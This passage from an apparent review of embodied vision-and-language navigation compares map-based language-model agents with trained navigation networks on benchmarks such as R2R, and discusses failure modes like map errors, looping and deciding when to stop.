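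The evidence doesn't fully support the argument. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, adding the score corrections raised success from 70.5% to 71.6% of 1,000 searches, which could be chance, and SPL from 28.1 to 31.9, a clearer gain. The share of searches in which the agent ran out of steps fell from 20.4% to 18.7%. But the researchers didn't give the same agent the same information as text, so the test doesn't show that the information is more useful in the map. The best result, 75.9% success and an SPL of 43.2, came from switching to Gemini 3 Flash.

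The underlying pipeline may matter more than the corrections. Without the corrections or the short hints about objects, the system still found the target 69.9% of the time with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The same model completed only about 37% of the object searches in *VLN-MME*, even though the agent could stop up to 3 metres from the target there, instead of 1. The houses and targets were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that exact positions, depth and a map kept by software help a small model a lot.

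### Models trained to navigate

The language models described so far in this section had no special training in navigation. Networks trained on R2R do much better. DUET, a 2022 network that also stores a graph of visited places, succeeds on 72% of R2R's test routes in unfamiliar buildings, compared with NavGPT's 34%. Before its navigation training, DUET scored 1%. It also uses coordinates, which only confused GPT-4V, so the best kind of map depends on what the model has been trained to use.

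In *NavGPT-2*, Zhou, Hong and colleagues (2024) tried to close the gap by connecting a language model, whose weights they left unchanged, to a trained navigation network. The combined system reached 70% on the same routes.

Mistral AI's *Robostral Navigate*, an 8-billion-parameter model, steers a robot using one ordinary camera. It succeeds on 76.6% of R2R-CE routes in buildings it didn't see in training, without fixed viewpoints to choose from. That is 9.7 points above the best earlier single-camera system and 4.5 points above the best system with depth sensors or several cameras. Mistral AI trained it entirely in simulation, first on about 400,000 routes through 6,000 scenes and then by trial and error, which added 3.2 points.

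Robostral Navigate marks the spot in the current image where the robot should go next and gives the direction it should face on arrival. If the spot is out of view, it gives a distance and a turn instead. Because it usually points, the model rarely has to estimate distances in metres from an image, a step that went wrong when the robot dog hit a trash can. It takes the instruction and its past observations as input, apparently with no separate map.

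This doesn't show that maps are unnecessary. R2R routes are short, and an agent succeeds if it stops within 3 metres of the goal. A heading error of 5° moves it only about 0.9 metres sideways over 10 metres. Mistral AI also shows the robot following one long instruction through a working office, but gives no success rate for routes of that length.

### Mistakes a map leaves in place

If a map contains errors, the agent plans from them. Rajvanshi and colleagues report that the software puts glass doors in the wrong place because the depth camera measures the distance to whatever is behind the glass. In another run, the only way to the target was through an open door, but from most of the room the agent couldn't see that it was open. The robot kept going back to the middle of the room to look again and never left. A wrong entry can stay on the map because nothing the agent does would reveal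 the error, as with the false notes that held up the Pokémon players for hours.

Even a correct map doesn't help an agent recognise what the instruction refers to. Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen most often looped because it failed to recognise a room or area (37 cases), misunderstood stairs (30) or missed an object (25). The model often named the staircase correctly in its reasoning and then walked past it. In NavGPT, the captions sometimes left out the object the instruction mentioned, so GPT-4 had to explore without it.

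The agent also has to decide when to stop. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) treats a large gap between success and oracle success as a sign of trouble with this decision.

| Agent | Task | Stopped within 3 m | Came within 3 m at some point |
|---|---|---|---|
| NavGPT with GPT-4 | R2R | 34% | 42% |
| MapGPT with GPT-4 | R2R | 39% | 58% |
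| GPT-5 with text history | R2R, 200 routes | 39% | 58% |
| GPT-5 with text history | Find an object | 48% | 79% |
| NavGPT-2 (trained) | R2R | 70% | 78% |
| DUET (trained) | R2R | 72% | 81% |

MapGPT came near the goal far more often than NavGPT, but most of those extra approaches didn't end in successful stops. Some of the gap arises because an agent that explores more will pass near the goal by accident. The survey's formula also uses straight-line distance, so an agent counts as near the goal even if it is on the other side of a wall. But in one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the agent recognised the treadmill it was looking for, moved away, looped round the room and only then stopped.

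NavGPT's agents, by contrast, tended to stop as soon as the target came into view, because they didn't know how far away it was. Giving them the distances to objects raised the success rate by 0.7 percentage points, or one or two walks out of 216, so the distances alone didn't solve the problem.

The agent in *SkillNav* sometimes stops at the wrong object, even though a separate model call checks the target first. With Gemini 3 Flash, 13.4% of searches ran out of steps and 10.7% ended at the wrong object. The agent got stuck and looped less often than with the weaker model, but it chose the wrong object slightly more often. It found 82% of sofas but only 57% of plants, and the researchers think that a switched-off television or a small plant on a crowded shelf is hard to identify. Once the agent mistakes one object for another, the software gives the wrong spot on the map the top score, and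 the agent walks straight to it.
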